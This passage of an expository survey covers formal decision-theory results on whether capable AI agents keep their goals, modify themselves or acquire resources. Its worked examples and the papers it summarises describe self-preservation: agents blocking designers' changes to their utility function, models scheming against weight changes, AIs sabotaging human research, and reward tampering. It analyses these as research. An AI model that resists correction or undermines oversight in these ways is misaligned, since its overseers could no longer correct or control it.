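$$\arg\max_{(A,T)\in C}\ \sum_{e_1,\dots,e_N} U(e_1,\dots,e_N)\, P(e_1,\dots,e_N \mid A(m_1),\dots,A(m_N)).$$

The utility function and the prior belong to the shaper, and the automaton needs neither. Omohundro adds that the shaper may prefer a utility function on sequences of environment states, since most engineering tasks aim to affect the world. This avoids some of the problems with delusion boxes.

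In the naming problem, an automaton without memory is right half the time, and one with one bit of memory is always right. A shaper that gets a utility of 1 from a right answer should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.5 units of utility for that bit.

As the shaper can afford more computation, the best automaton passes through a series of architectures. Omohundro gives an example of a task for which each of the simpler ones is enough:

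| Architecture | How it chooses | A task for which it suffices |
|---|---|---|
| constant action | always does the same thing | a line with a reward at the left end and a punishment at the right |
| stimulus-response | looks up an action for its latest percept | a grid with a reward at the centre, where the percept shows which way the centre lies |
| simple learning | estimates a few unknown quantities | two levers with unknown payoffs |
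| deliberation | builds a model and reasons about it | one of several complex environments, with too little memory to store a policy for each |

The systems that come after deliberative ones also reason about some of their own reasoning. Self-improving systems, which can redesign themselves completely, come next, and fully rational systems come last.

Expected utility never falls along this series, because a system can leave extra resources unused. Omohundro expects that the gains will "usually" shrink as resources grow, since the first bits of computation capture the broad structure of the environment and later ones add detail. There are simple exceptions. Suppose an agent sees four random bits and has to repeat all of them. With no memory, its chance of success is 1/16. Each bit of memory doubles that chance, so the fourth bit adds more than the first three together.

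A shaped system can rationally keep a vulnerability if the memory needed to remove it is more useful elsewhere. This claim is weaker and more believable than the one from 2007. But the definition requires a fully rational shaper. Omohundro's examples of shapers include evolution, AI researchers and self-improving systems that shape their own successors, none of which can evaluate the formula. A self-improving system that is not yet rational may choose its successor badly, so the definition describes the result of good self-improvement but doesn't show that self-improvement will be good.

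### Must every pair of outcomes be comparable?

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so an agent that has one can compare any two outcomes. Omohundro said in a November 2007 talk that the expected utility theorem requires this ability. He considered the requirement reasonable because a system may have to choose between any two outcomes.

Thornley calls this a bad argument. An agent that has to choose may choose arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice doesn't show that it values the two outcomes equally. In his example, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But the agent may still have no preference between the album and the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates completeness.

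Because of this gap, the absence of circular preferences does not guarantee a utility function. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between either of them and the album. These preferences are not circular. But if "no preference" meant equal utility, the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, which have different utilities. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooks completeness and therefore mistakes the absence of circular preferences for a full ranking.

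Gaps in an agent's preferences may also be vulnerabilities. Thornley discusses a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent starts with the egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it may swap the egg for the album. It also has no preference between the album and the egg with a one-dollar fine, so it may swap again. It would then have the egg and be a dollar poorer, even though it knew about both offers from the start.

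The agent's preferences allow it to make both swaps, but also to refuse either one. Thornley proposes that the agent avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, after giving up the egg, the agent refuses the egg with the fine and keeps the album.

He also argues that this policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent turned down the egg and now has to choose between two options, $B$ and $C$. The policy would force a bad choice only if it ruled out $B$ as worse than the egg and left $C$, which is worse than $B$. But then $C$ would also be worse than the egg, so an agent that looked ahead would not have turned the egg down.

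As worded, the policy covers only options the agent has already turned down, so it misses a case. Suppose the agent can swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. If it keeps the egg at the start, it complies with the policy because it has not yet turned anything down, but it ends up with less than it could have had. It can avoid this by ruling out, at the start, every complete plan whose result is worse than another's, then choosing one of the remaining plans and following it. If there are finitely many plans and the agent's preferences are not circular, at least one plan always remains. Such an agent never ends up with a result it considers worse than one it could have had, and it still has no utility function over eggs and albums.

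An agent like this needs a memory, because whether it accepts the egg with the fine in exchange for the album depends on whether it once had the egg. Its policy therefore depends on its history as well as on what it has now. The memory takes some resources, but few compared with those needed to apply the formula for rational action.

Thornley's title makes the broader claim that none of the results people cite as coherence theorems shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else accept avoidable losses. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possibility a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

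A commenter on the essay replied with a small theorem about avoidable losses. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no round trip can lose it money, its preferences cannot be circular. The proof is Omohundro's example of driving around the bay. Thornley accepted the theorem but observed that it rules out only circular preferences, and the commenter agreed that it assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about wording. The commenter thought a summary in English need not list every assumption, while Thornley thought an assumption on which the conclusion depends should not go unstated for fifteen years. Thornley's position is stronger, because Omohundro needed a result that did not assume completeness.

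### Would a capable system remove its vulnerabilities?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a version of the argument about AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans. The argument rests on three claims: anyone can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, meaning lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss; AI systems this capable will avoid exploitation; and it is useful to know that they act as expected utility maximisers. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects all three claims.

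His objection to the first claim concerns continuity. An agent that violates this axiom by refusing any risk of some terrible outcome will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of it, and will also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The agent gets something for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though its choice may look foolish. Bales reports that nobody has found a true exploitation argument for continuity. One could drop the axiom, and there are mathematical models of agents without it, but they support fewer predictions about what an agent will do. Bales takes more seriously the option of keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption.

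Bales is less sceptical than Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the money pump succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't argue the point at length. They differ partly because they mean different things by a preference. Bales defines it as a disposition to choose, and on that definition a forced choice does reveal something. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy will take the fined egg for the album on one occasion and refuse it on another. Its choices depend on the history of offers, and there may be no fixed fact about how it would choose between the two objects.

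Bales's case against the second claim is directly relevant to Omohundro's third premise, that self-improving systems will remove even the vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. A vulnerability does no harm unless someone exploits it, and to do that they must know about it, want to use it and have something suitable to trade. Would-be exploiters also have easier methods, such as lies and threats, which work just as well on an expected utility maximiser. Suppose that a vulnerability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever losing a system 100 units. Removing it saves 0.01 units on average, so it is only worth removing if doing so takes less than that.

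Bales lists several such drawbacks. A system could put the effort of tidying its preferences into something else, such as understanding the stock market better. Maximising expected utility over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and even an approximation takes resources. The most interesting drawback arises when a system with circular preferences shapes its own successor, because it must remove one of its preferences to break the circle. If the agent from Palo Alto removes its preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, it saves fuel, but its successor will settle in Berkeley and refuse even a free ride to Palo Alto, which the present agent would consider a mistake.

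Omohundro had already said that a system weighs the costs of changing itself, so he and Bales differ mostly about how large those costs are. As evidence, Bales points to company boards, many of which decide by majority vote despite facing strong competition. Majority voting can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting, presumably because nobody exploits the circle often enough to matter or because voting has other advantages. Bales also cites observations that many animals come closer to the axioms than humans do, which suggests that more intelligence need not mean fewer violations. He concedes that neither point is decisive. The comparison with boards is also limited because Omohundro's argument depends on a system's ability to rewrite itself,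 and a board cannot rewrite its own members.

Bales accepts a weaker conclusion, that the risk of exploitation pushes capable systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly in situations they often meet and in which someone is likely to take advantage of them. Omohundro made a similar point about evolution and the bird.

Such a push would be hard to confirm by observing present systems. The essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* notes that language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, as an expected utility maximiser might. It raises two possible explanations: almost any sufficiently smart mind would do this, or the models are imitating people's predictions about AI. The behaviour fits both, but only the first supports Omohundro's argument.

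Bales's last objection would apply even if the rest of the argument worked. Any behaviour maximises expected utility for some choice of utilities and probabilities, so knowing that a system is an expected utility maximiser isn't enough to predict what it will do. We also need to know which utility functions such systems are likely to have. Bales suggests studying how current training methods shape a system's goals, or arguing that capable systems tend to have simple goals. He adds that this knowledge may be more informative than the expected utility model.

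## Would an agent change its own utility function? Formal models, 2011–2026

Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving systems would tend to protect their utility functions. If an agent wants its machine to produce as much as possible, a future version of the agent that wanted something else would probably produce less, so the change is a mistake by the agent's present goal. Omohundro made this argument in words, and from 2011 on several researchers restated it in terms of policies and interaction histories. They found that it holds for some ways of planning and fails for others. An agent with a slightly different rule for evaluating its own future would replace its utility function at the first opportunity.

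### Policies that choose their successors

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard lets a policy choose its own replacement. After an interaction history $h$, a self-modifying policy $\pi$ returns a pair $\langle a', \pi' \rangle$, where $a'$ is the next action and $\pi'$ is the policy the agent will follow after that. Hibbard's utility function $u(h)$ gives a number between 0 and 1 at every step. It works like a reward, except that it can depend on the whole history so far. The value of a policy is

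$$v(\pi,h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi,ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi,hao),$$

where $\rho(o \mid ha)$ is the agent's probability for the observation $o$. The optimal self-modifying policy $\pi^*$ picks the best pair of action and next policy after every history. Hibbard proves that the next policy it picks is always $\pi^*$ itself.

He argues by contradiction. Suppose that after some history the agent would do strictly better by switching from $\pi^*$ to another policy $\pi'$. Then $\pi'$ must have a higher value than $\pi^*$ after some observation. Both policies have the same utility at that point, so $\pi'$ must continue with a better pair of action and next policy. But $\pi^*$ already chooses the best pair after every history, so a better pair cannot exist.

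Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program. He also assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since it otherwise has no reason to make the effort. Jürgen Schmidhuber had built the same rule into his Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Without the rule, Hibbard's proof would not rule out the agent switching to a policy it considers equally good.

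Hibbard argues that the result still allows an agent to improve its beliefs. The agent has to evaluate a better prediction model by looking back, because looking forward would require using its existing model. For example, an agent that gives upgrades a 0.8 chance of success can learn that the true figure is 0.6 from how past upgrades turned out, but not from forecasts that assume 0.8. In Hibbard's framework, this learning is part of the agent's definition, not an action it chooses. The framework also leaves out the agent's hardware, so the proof doesn't rule out adding memory or sensors.

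### Modifying a policy or a utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general model. Each action combines a world action, such as "work", with a choice of what the agent will be like at the next step. In the policy version, the agent chooses its next policy $\pi_{t+1}$. In the utility version, it chooses its next utility function $u_{t+1}$ and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can leave itself unmodified by choosing its current policy or utility function again.

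The agent selects a policy by name, for instance by giving the source code of a program. A policy assigns an action to every history, and there are always more such assignments than actions, so some policies have no name and the agent cannot choose them. A learning algorithm that changes its behavior with experience does not modify its policy in this sense, because it follows one fixed rule from histories to actions.

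Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs and utilities depend only on world actions and percepts, not on which modifications the agent has made. A designer could instead write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function, but would then need exceptions for useful changes, such as one that makes the program faster without changing what it does. It may be hard to allow those changes and no others.

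The model exaggerates what real agents can do, because it lets the agent make any modification it can name at any step. This makes a proof of safety more useful, because if an agent with unlimited opportunities to modify itself doesn't change its goals, an agent with fewer opportunities won't either.

### Three ways to value the future

Let $h$ be the history before step $t$, $a_t$ the agent's action, and $h'$ the history after the agent acts and receives its next percept. In each definition below, $Q$ is the value of taking $a_t$ and $V$ is the value of continuing from $h'$.

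A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have by then:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big].$$

An ignorant agent evaluates all future steps with its current utility function $u_t$, and expects to go on following its current policy $\pi$ whatever modification it makes:

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big].$$

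A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but expects its future actions to come from the policy that it has just chosen:

$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big].$$

The upgradable machine shows how much these small changes matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, upgrading the basic machine at once has a value of 14.4. Suppose the agent can also idle or spend one step rewriting its own utility function, and that both actions give a reward of 0. After the rewrite, it assigns a utility of 3 to every state and leaves the machine idle.

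| Agent | Utility function used for later steps | Policy expected after the rewrite | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | new | idle forever | $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ | rewrite |
| ignorant | current | upgrade, then work | $0.9 \times 14.4 = 12.96$ | upgrade |
| realistic | current | idle forever | 0 | upgrade |

The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 3 per step forever, which is worth 30 from the next step on. (Everitt and colleagues' formula also applies the new function to the rewriting step, which would raise the total from 27 to 30.) After the rewrite, the machine produces nothing. The agent would not make every such change. If the new function assigned 1.6 or less to each state, rewriting would be worth no more than upgrading.

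The ignorant agent is right to decline the rewrite here, but it does so only because rewriting would delay the upgrade by one step. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a modification is part of an ordinary action and takes no extra time, so the agent could upgrade and rewrite in the same step. It values doing both at 14.4, the same as upgrading alone, so it may do either.

After the rewrite, every action looks equally good to the new agent, so it might do something other than idle. Even if it happened to keep upgrading and working, rewriting would be worth 12.96 to the realistic agent, which is less than 14.4 because of the lost step.

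### What each agent will do

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each way of valuing the future. They judge the outcome by the agent's original utility function $u_1$, which they assume describes what the designer wants.

For the hedonistic agent, replacing its utility function with a constant 1 is always optimal. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a value above $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an agent that assigns 1 to everything reaches that value. Predicting its later actions correctly doesn't change this, since the agent will assign 1 to their results too. The worst case they describe is a "survival agent", which cares only about continuing to exist to keep collecting utility, and which may be hard to stop. An agent might also end up not caring whether anyone switches it off. They leave open which of these will happen.

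Self-modification makes no difference to the value the ignorant agent assigns to an action, because its beliefs and utilities depend only on world actions and percepts, and it expects to take the same world actions whether or not it modifies itself. It might therefore modify itself by accident, like the Mars rover in Everitt and colleagues' example, which runs into a rock and damages its own computer.

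The theorem about the realistic agent is the one that supports Omohundro. If the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value, then at every later step

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

Whatever policy $\pi_t$ the agent has adopted by time $t$, its next action is as good, according to the original utility function, as the one the original policy would have chosen.

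The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to now and considers a successor policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping $\pi_1$, and the agent doesn't choose it. The next policy therefore acts optimally too, and the same argument applies at the following step.

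Everitt and colleagues don't need Hibbard's rule about ties, because they show that all of the realistic agent's optimal policies make only harmless modifications. Hibbard shows only that one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues' guarantee is limited to histories that can occur. For example, an agent that has just worked may adopt a successor that would have smashed the machine if the agent had idled.

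They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and how. For example, the rover has to know what a rock would do to its computer. Everitt and colleagues call learning about such consequences an important next step.

### What a realistic agent still does wrong

A realistic agent keeps its utility function but may interfere with the percepts the function depends on. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic agent would not, because afterwards it would stop trying to win and would collect fewer rewards. The realistic agent might still alter the chess program to reward lost games. The agent in the earlier example likewise rewired its meter without changing its utility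 function.

If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent has a reason to keep the mistake. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a short online essay, applies this to self-improvement in general and predicts that an AI able to change itself probably will, but not necessarily in ways that people would like. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist its designers' corrections, though this goes beyond their theorem because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

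The machine example shows why the agent would resist a change to its utility function. Suppose the machine is already improved and earns 2 per step. After the first step, there is a 0.5 chance that the designers will decide they want quiet and give the agent a utility function that makes it idle. If the agent works and allows the change, its expected utility under its current utility function is $2 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times 20 = 11$. If it spends the first step blocking the change, its expected utility is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

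Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn its utility function instead. The agent starts with several candidate functions $U$ and weights each by its probability given the history. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that this is equivalent to having a single utility function that never changes,

$$u'(h) = \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h).$$

An agent that maximises $u'$ has a reason to keep learning. Suppose one candidate utility function gives 2 per step for working and the other gives 2 per step for idling. The agent considers them equally likely, and the designers will announce the right one after the first step. If the agent listens, it expects $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$. If it blocks the announcement, it can expect at most 1 per step, or 10 in total. A realistic agent would therefore welcome information about a fixed utility function, even though it would resist a change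 to that function.

This only works if the designers can say in advance how the agent should interpret what they tell it. The agent would also have a reason to influence the announcement if it could do so and one candidate offered higher utilities than the other.

Everitt and colleagues mention exploration as another difficulty. Designers often make an agent occasionally try random actions in case its beliefs are wrong. These actions usually lower the agent's expected utility as judged by its own beliefs, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. An agent with a dogmatic prior against upgrades would then lose its best chance of learning that they work.

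### When the agent makes small mistakes

A perfect planner never chooses a successor that is even slightly worse. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent's choices are only nearly optimal. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimiser if the value of its choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. For a self-modifying agent that meets this condition at the start, they prove that the expected loss of future value at step $t$ can be as large as about

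$$\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The second term is the largest value the agent can have, so beyond a certain step it may lose everything.

This follows from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the first step. The agent's initial choice may lose up to $\varepsilon$ in value, measured at the first step, so $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, which grows exponentially with $t$.

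Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step when it works and 0 when it idles, and let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Working forever then has a discounted value of 10. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies in which each one selects the next. With these numbers, the first 44 policies work and all later ones idle. Measured from the first step, the idling lowers the discounted value by only $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$. This is less than $\varepsilon$, so the first policy counts as nearly optimal, even though the agent receives nothing from step 45 on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same bound allows the agent to lose all reward from step 689 at the earliest, and with $\gamma = 0.5$, from step 6.

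An agent that cannot modify itself could also follow a policy that works for 44 steps and then idles, and at the start it would be just as close to optimal. Tětek and colleagues find a difference between the two agents because they assume that an agent without self-modification remains an $\varepsilon$-optimiser after every history. That would be true of a program that reruns the same fairly good planner at each step. A self-modifying agent can replace its planner with a worse one, so its good performance today guarantees less about its performance later.

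The whole loss is minor by the agent's own discounted evaluation, worth at most $\varepsilon$ at the start. It matters to people who care about later steps as much as earlier ones. Tětek and colleagues think people would often care this way, because designers may introduce a discount factor merely to make planning easier.

Their bound also limits only the average loss over possible percepts. If a percept has a probability of only 0.01, the agent can adopt a successor that works after every other percept and idles forever after this one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected loss at the start is $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$, within the allowed 0.1, but if the percept occurs, the agent loses all utility from the second step on.

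Imperfect knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect planning. If a perfect planner's utility function is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the agent misjudges the value of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It may overrate the policy it chooses by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this comes to 0.2 out of a possible 10. If instead the agent's probabilities for the next percept are off by up to 0.01, the loss is at most

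$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} \approx 1.65.$$

Neither bound grows with time. A perfect planner chooses successors that act optimally by its own slightly mistaken standards, so the mistake stays the same size. Tětek and colleagues find the same result for an agent that discounts too steeply.

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives a shorter proof of Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents. Tětek and colleagues claim that the original version is slightly too strong, because the equality holds only with probability 1 and can fail in cases with probability 0. But both papers define beliefs so that every percept has positive probability. With finitely many percepts, every finite history that the agent's choices allow then has positive probability too, so the exception seems to arise only without that assumption.

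Tětek and colleagues study the worst case and do not claim that a typical agent would decline this fast. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model such knowledge may not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

### Modifications that prevent learning

In the models so far, the agent begins with beliefs about every possible environment and learns by updating them. A practical learning program searches a limited family of prediction rules for one that fits its data. Self-modification can enlarge this family. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025; published in a journal in 2026) gives an exact condition under which the program can still learn.

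The condition uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no prediction rules is. It is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family contains a rule to match every possible pattern of answers. Suppose an agent predicts from a machine's age whether an upgrade will succeed. The rules of the form "it succeeds if the machine is younger than $c$ years" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give either answer for a single machine, but no rule predicts success for the older of two machines and failure for the younger.

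Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the family of all prediction rules that the agent could reach through the modifications its utility function leads it to accept. The theorem is that the agent can learn from this family, whatever process generates the data, if and only if the VC dimension of $\mathcal{G}$ is at most some finite number $K$. Learning here means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough. With $m$ examples and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of every rule in $\mathcal{G}$ on new cases differs from its error rate on the examples by at most

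$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A rule that does best on the examples is therefore within twice this amount of the best rule in the family. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

If a family of rules has infinite VC dimension, there are arbitrarily large sets of cases on which it can match every pattern of answers. Suppose the agent may replace its age rule with a table that lists any number of exceptions. Each new exception improves the fit to past upgrades, so an agent that values a good fit has a reason to add it. After 100 upgrades, some table matches all 100 results, but other tables match them equally well and make the opposite prediction for the next machine. The record alone therefore gives the agent no reason to trust its table.

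The result applies the classical theorem about VC dimension to everything the agent might turn itself into. It is useful mainly because it identifies this as the right family to measure. Simple current rules are not enough if the agent's own modifications will lead it to arbitrarily complicated ones. The condition is strict because it requires one sample size that works for every possible source of data. An agent that prefers simpler tables can still learn from a family with infinite VC dimension when the truth is fairly simple, as AIXI's preference for short programs illustrates, but it cannot know in advance how many examples it will need.

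*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), a position paper, applies the result to the control of AI systems. Training with human feedback and testing by deliberate attack both provide a limited number of corrections, from which designers hope the system will generalise. If the system has modified itself so that its family of rules is too flexible, it can satisfy every correction and still behave as before in other cases. An agent that doesn't resist correction could therefore still learn very little from it.

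### Salib's argument against self-improvement

The agents in Everitt and colleagues' model know exactly what each possible successor would do. An AI deciding whether to train a more capable version of itself may not know what that version would do. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, concludes that such an AI would usually refuse to train it. People have reason to fear building an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, and Salib, a law professor, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear its improved successor.

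Salib considers several ways an AI could try to copy its own goals into a successor. An AI that makes paper clips could copy the function its developers used to reward it. But if that function rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two systems will compete for the same metal. If both systems share a single reward function, their learned goals can still differ. The first AI may have come to value bending metal into clips because bending earned its rewards in training, while the successor might find that casting clips is more efficient and come to value that. The first AI would then consider the successor a failure, even though the successor does better by the standard of the reward function.

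Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, though the AI was rewarded only for opening chests. When the researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Goals learned in this way are spread over billions of numerical parameters that nobody can yet interpret, so an AI could not simply find its goals and copy them.

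Salib then asks in what order AI systems will acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with their own goals. If an AI can align successors before it can improve itself, it can improve itself without limit as soon as it gains that ability. If it recognises the risk first, it will not improve itself until it can align a successor.

He thinks an AI will most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve itself, and then to solve alignment. Before it can deliberately improve itself, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones, which is enough to recognise the risk. He puts alignment last because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. As evidence, he notes that most people can follow the argument for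 AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could also explain the risk when he wrote. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it.

Salib's AI is close to a realistic agent, because it uses its present goals to judge what its successor would do. An AI that doesn't recognise the risk resembles the ignorant agent, which ignores how a modification will affect its later actions. A hedonistic agent would have no reason to fear a successor that prefers casting, because it would count the successor's satisfaction as its own.

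But a realistic agent doesn't refuse every risky improvement. Suppose upgrading the machine also means retraining the control program. With probability $p$, the retrained program keeps the agent's goal, and otherwise it produces nothing the agent values. Upgrading is then worth $14.4p$, while working forever is worth 10, so the agent upgrades if $p$ is above about 0.69. If an improved machine earned 20 per step instead of 2, a probability of 0.07 would be enough. Salib shows that $p$ may be well below 1, but whether the agent should refuse also depends on how much it would gain.

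Waiting can be better than upgrading now or never upgrading. Suppose $p$ is 0.5 now, but the agent can raise it to 0.95 by studying alignment for five steps while it works. Upgrading now is worth 7.2, and never upgrading is worth 10. Studying first and then upgrading is worth $4.10 + 0.59 \times 13.68 \approx 12.2$, so the agent pauses, as Salib predicts. With the more profitable machine, upgrading now is worth 72. A five-step pause is still better, at about 85, but a ten-step pause is worth only about 54, so the agent would upgrade immediately. Salib expects a long pause because he expects alignment to be hard, but the longer the pause, the more discounting reduces the value of the later upgrade.

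The argument is strongest for improvements that involve training. An agent with an explicit utility function, like those in Everitt and colleagues' model, can pass it on unchanged. Even an agent that cannot read its own goals could run the same program on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this would be relatively safe, but replies that people might notice an AI building a chip factory, and that a much faster mind could still develop new priorities because it would face different opportunities. An AI could avoid building a factory by renting existing computers. Under some conditions an agent might also be able to prove that a successor is safe, though this raises logical problems of its own.

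Even if each AI preferred not to improve itself, competition might force them all to do so, as it may now be forcing companies and countries to develop AI they consider dangerous. Salib thinks AI systems could avoid this more easily than people, because they might show each other their code or recognise exact copies of themselves, and because there would be few of them at first. He also suggests that they might sabotage human research into more capable systems, partly because people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive. This part of his case is more speculative. An AI could use another's code as evidence of its intentions only if it could interpret that code, and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems is what made self-improvement risky in the first place.

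Improving in many small steps would not remove the risk. In a shorter version of his paper for the Alignment Forum, Salib notes that if an AI's goals changed along the way, the new version would want to keep its new goals. The original agent therefore has to judge the whole series in advance. If each rewrite preserves its goal with probability 0.9, a single rewrite exceeds the threshold of 0.69 in the machine example. If the same improvement took four rewrites, the probability of preserving the goal would fall to 0.66, and the agent should keep working with the basic machine.

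## Survival and resources as results about optimal policies, 2016–2021

An agent that keeps its utility function can act on it only while it is running, and it usually needs materials and energy too. Omohundro had therefore expected self-improving systems to defend themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a more general instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent that wants to build machines and an agent that wants to destroy machines both have a reason to resist being switched off.

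An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A proof of the instrumental convergence thesis therefore has to specify what the agents care about. One well-known attempt assumes a particular form of utility function and finds conditions under which the agent must take resources. Another considers every way of assigning rewards to states and counts how many favour staying switched on.

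### A universe of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions, each with a finite number of possible states. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. Because transitions are deterministic, each strategy leads to a single history rather than a probability distribution over histories.

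The agent also divides a set of resources among the regions. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because it makes further actions possible. One region can affect another only through resources.

The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and is a sum over the $n$ regions:

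$$U(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i).$$

The agent is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value for every state of that region. Its actions there can then serve only its aims in other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in one region that produces at least one new resource and in which every action gives back all the resources it used. Let $u$ be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without additional resources. Their main theorem has three conditions:

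- There is a plan for the other regions that is worth more than $u$.
- A cheap lunch in region $i$ supplies the resources for this plan in time.
- The cheap lunch itself needs only resources that the plan leaves free.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and any strategy that takes no resources from it gets at most $u$ utility from the other regions. If some available plan gets more than $u$ from those regions, every optimal strategy takes some resources from region $i$. This is because region $i$ contributes the same fixed amount of utility in both cases, so the plan has higher total utility than any strategy that takes nothing from region $i$.

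Suppose the agent gets 1 unit of utility if its machine is basic at the end and 2 if it is improved. An upgrade always succeeds but needs a spare part, and the only source of parts is a neighbour's machine, which the agent can dismantle without using any resources. If the agent is indifferent to the neighbour's machine, it takes the part. It also does so if it gets 0.5 units of utility from leaving that machine intact, because it would then get 1.5 in total, compared with 2 for taking the part. In general, the conclusion holds as long as the plan is worth more than $u + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference that the state of region $i$ can make to the agent's utility.

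This agent's utility depends only on the final state, so it would not object to dismantling the neighbour's machine and rebuilding it before the end. An agent that objects to the dismantling itself needs a utility function over histories, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why caring about a region may not protect it

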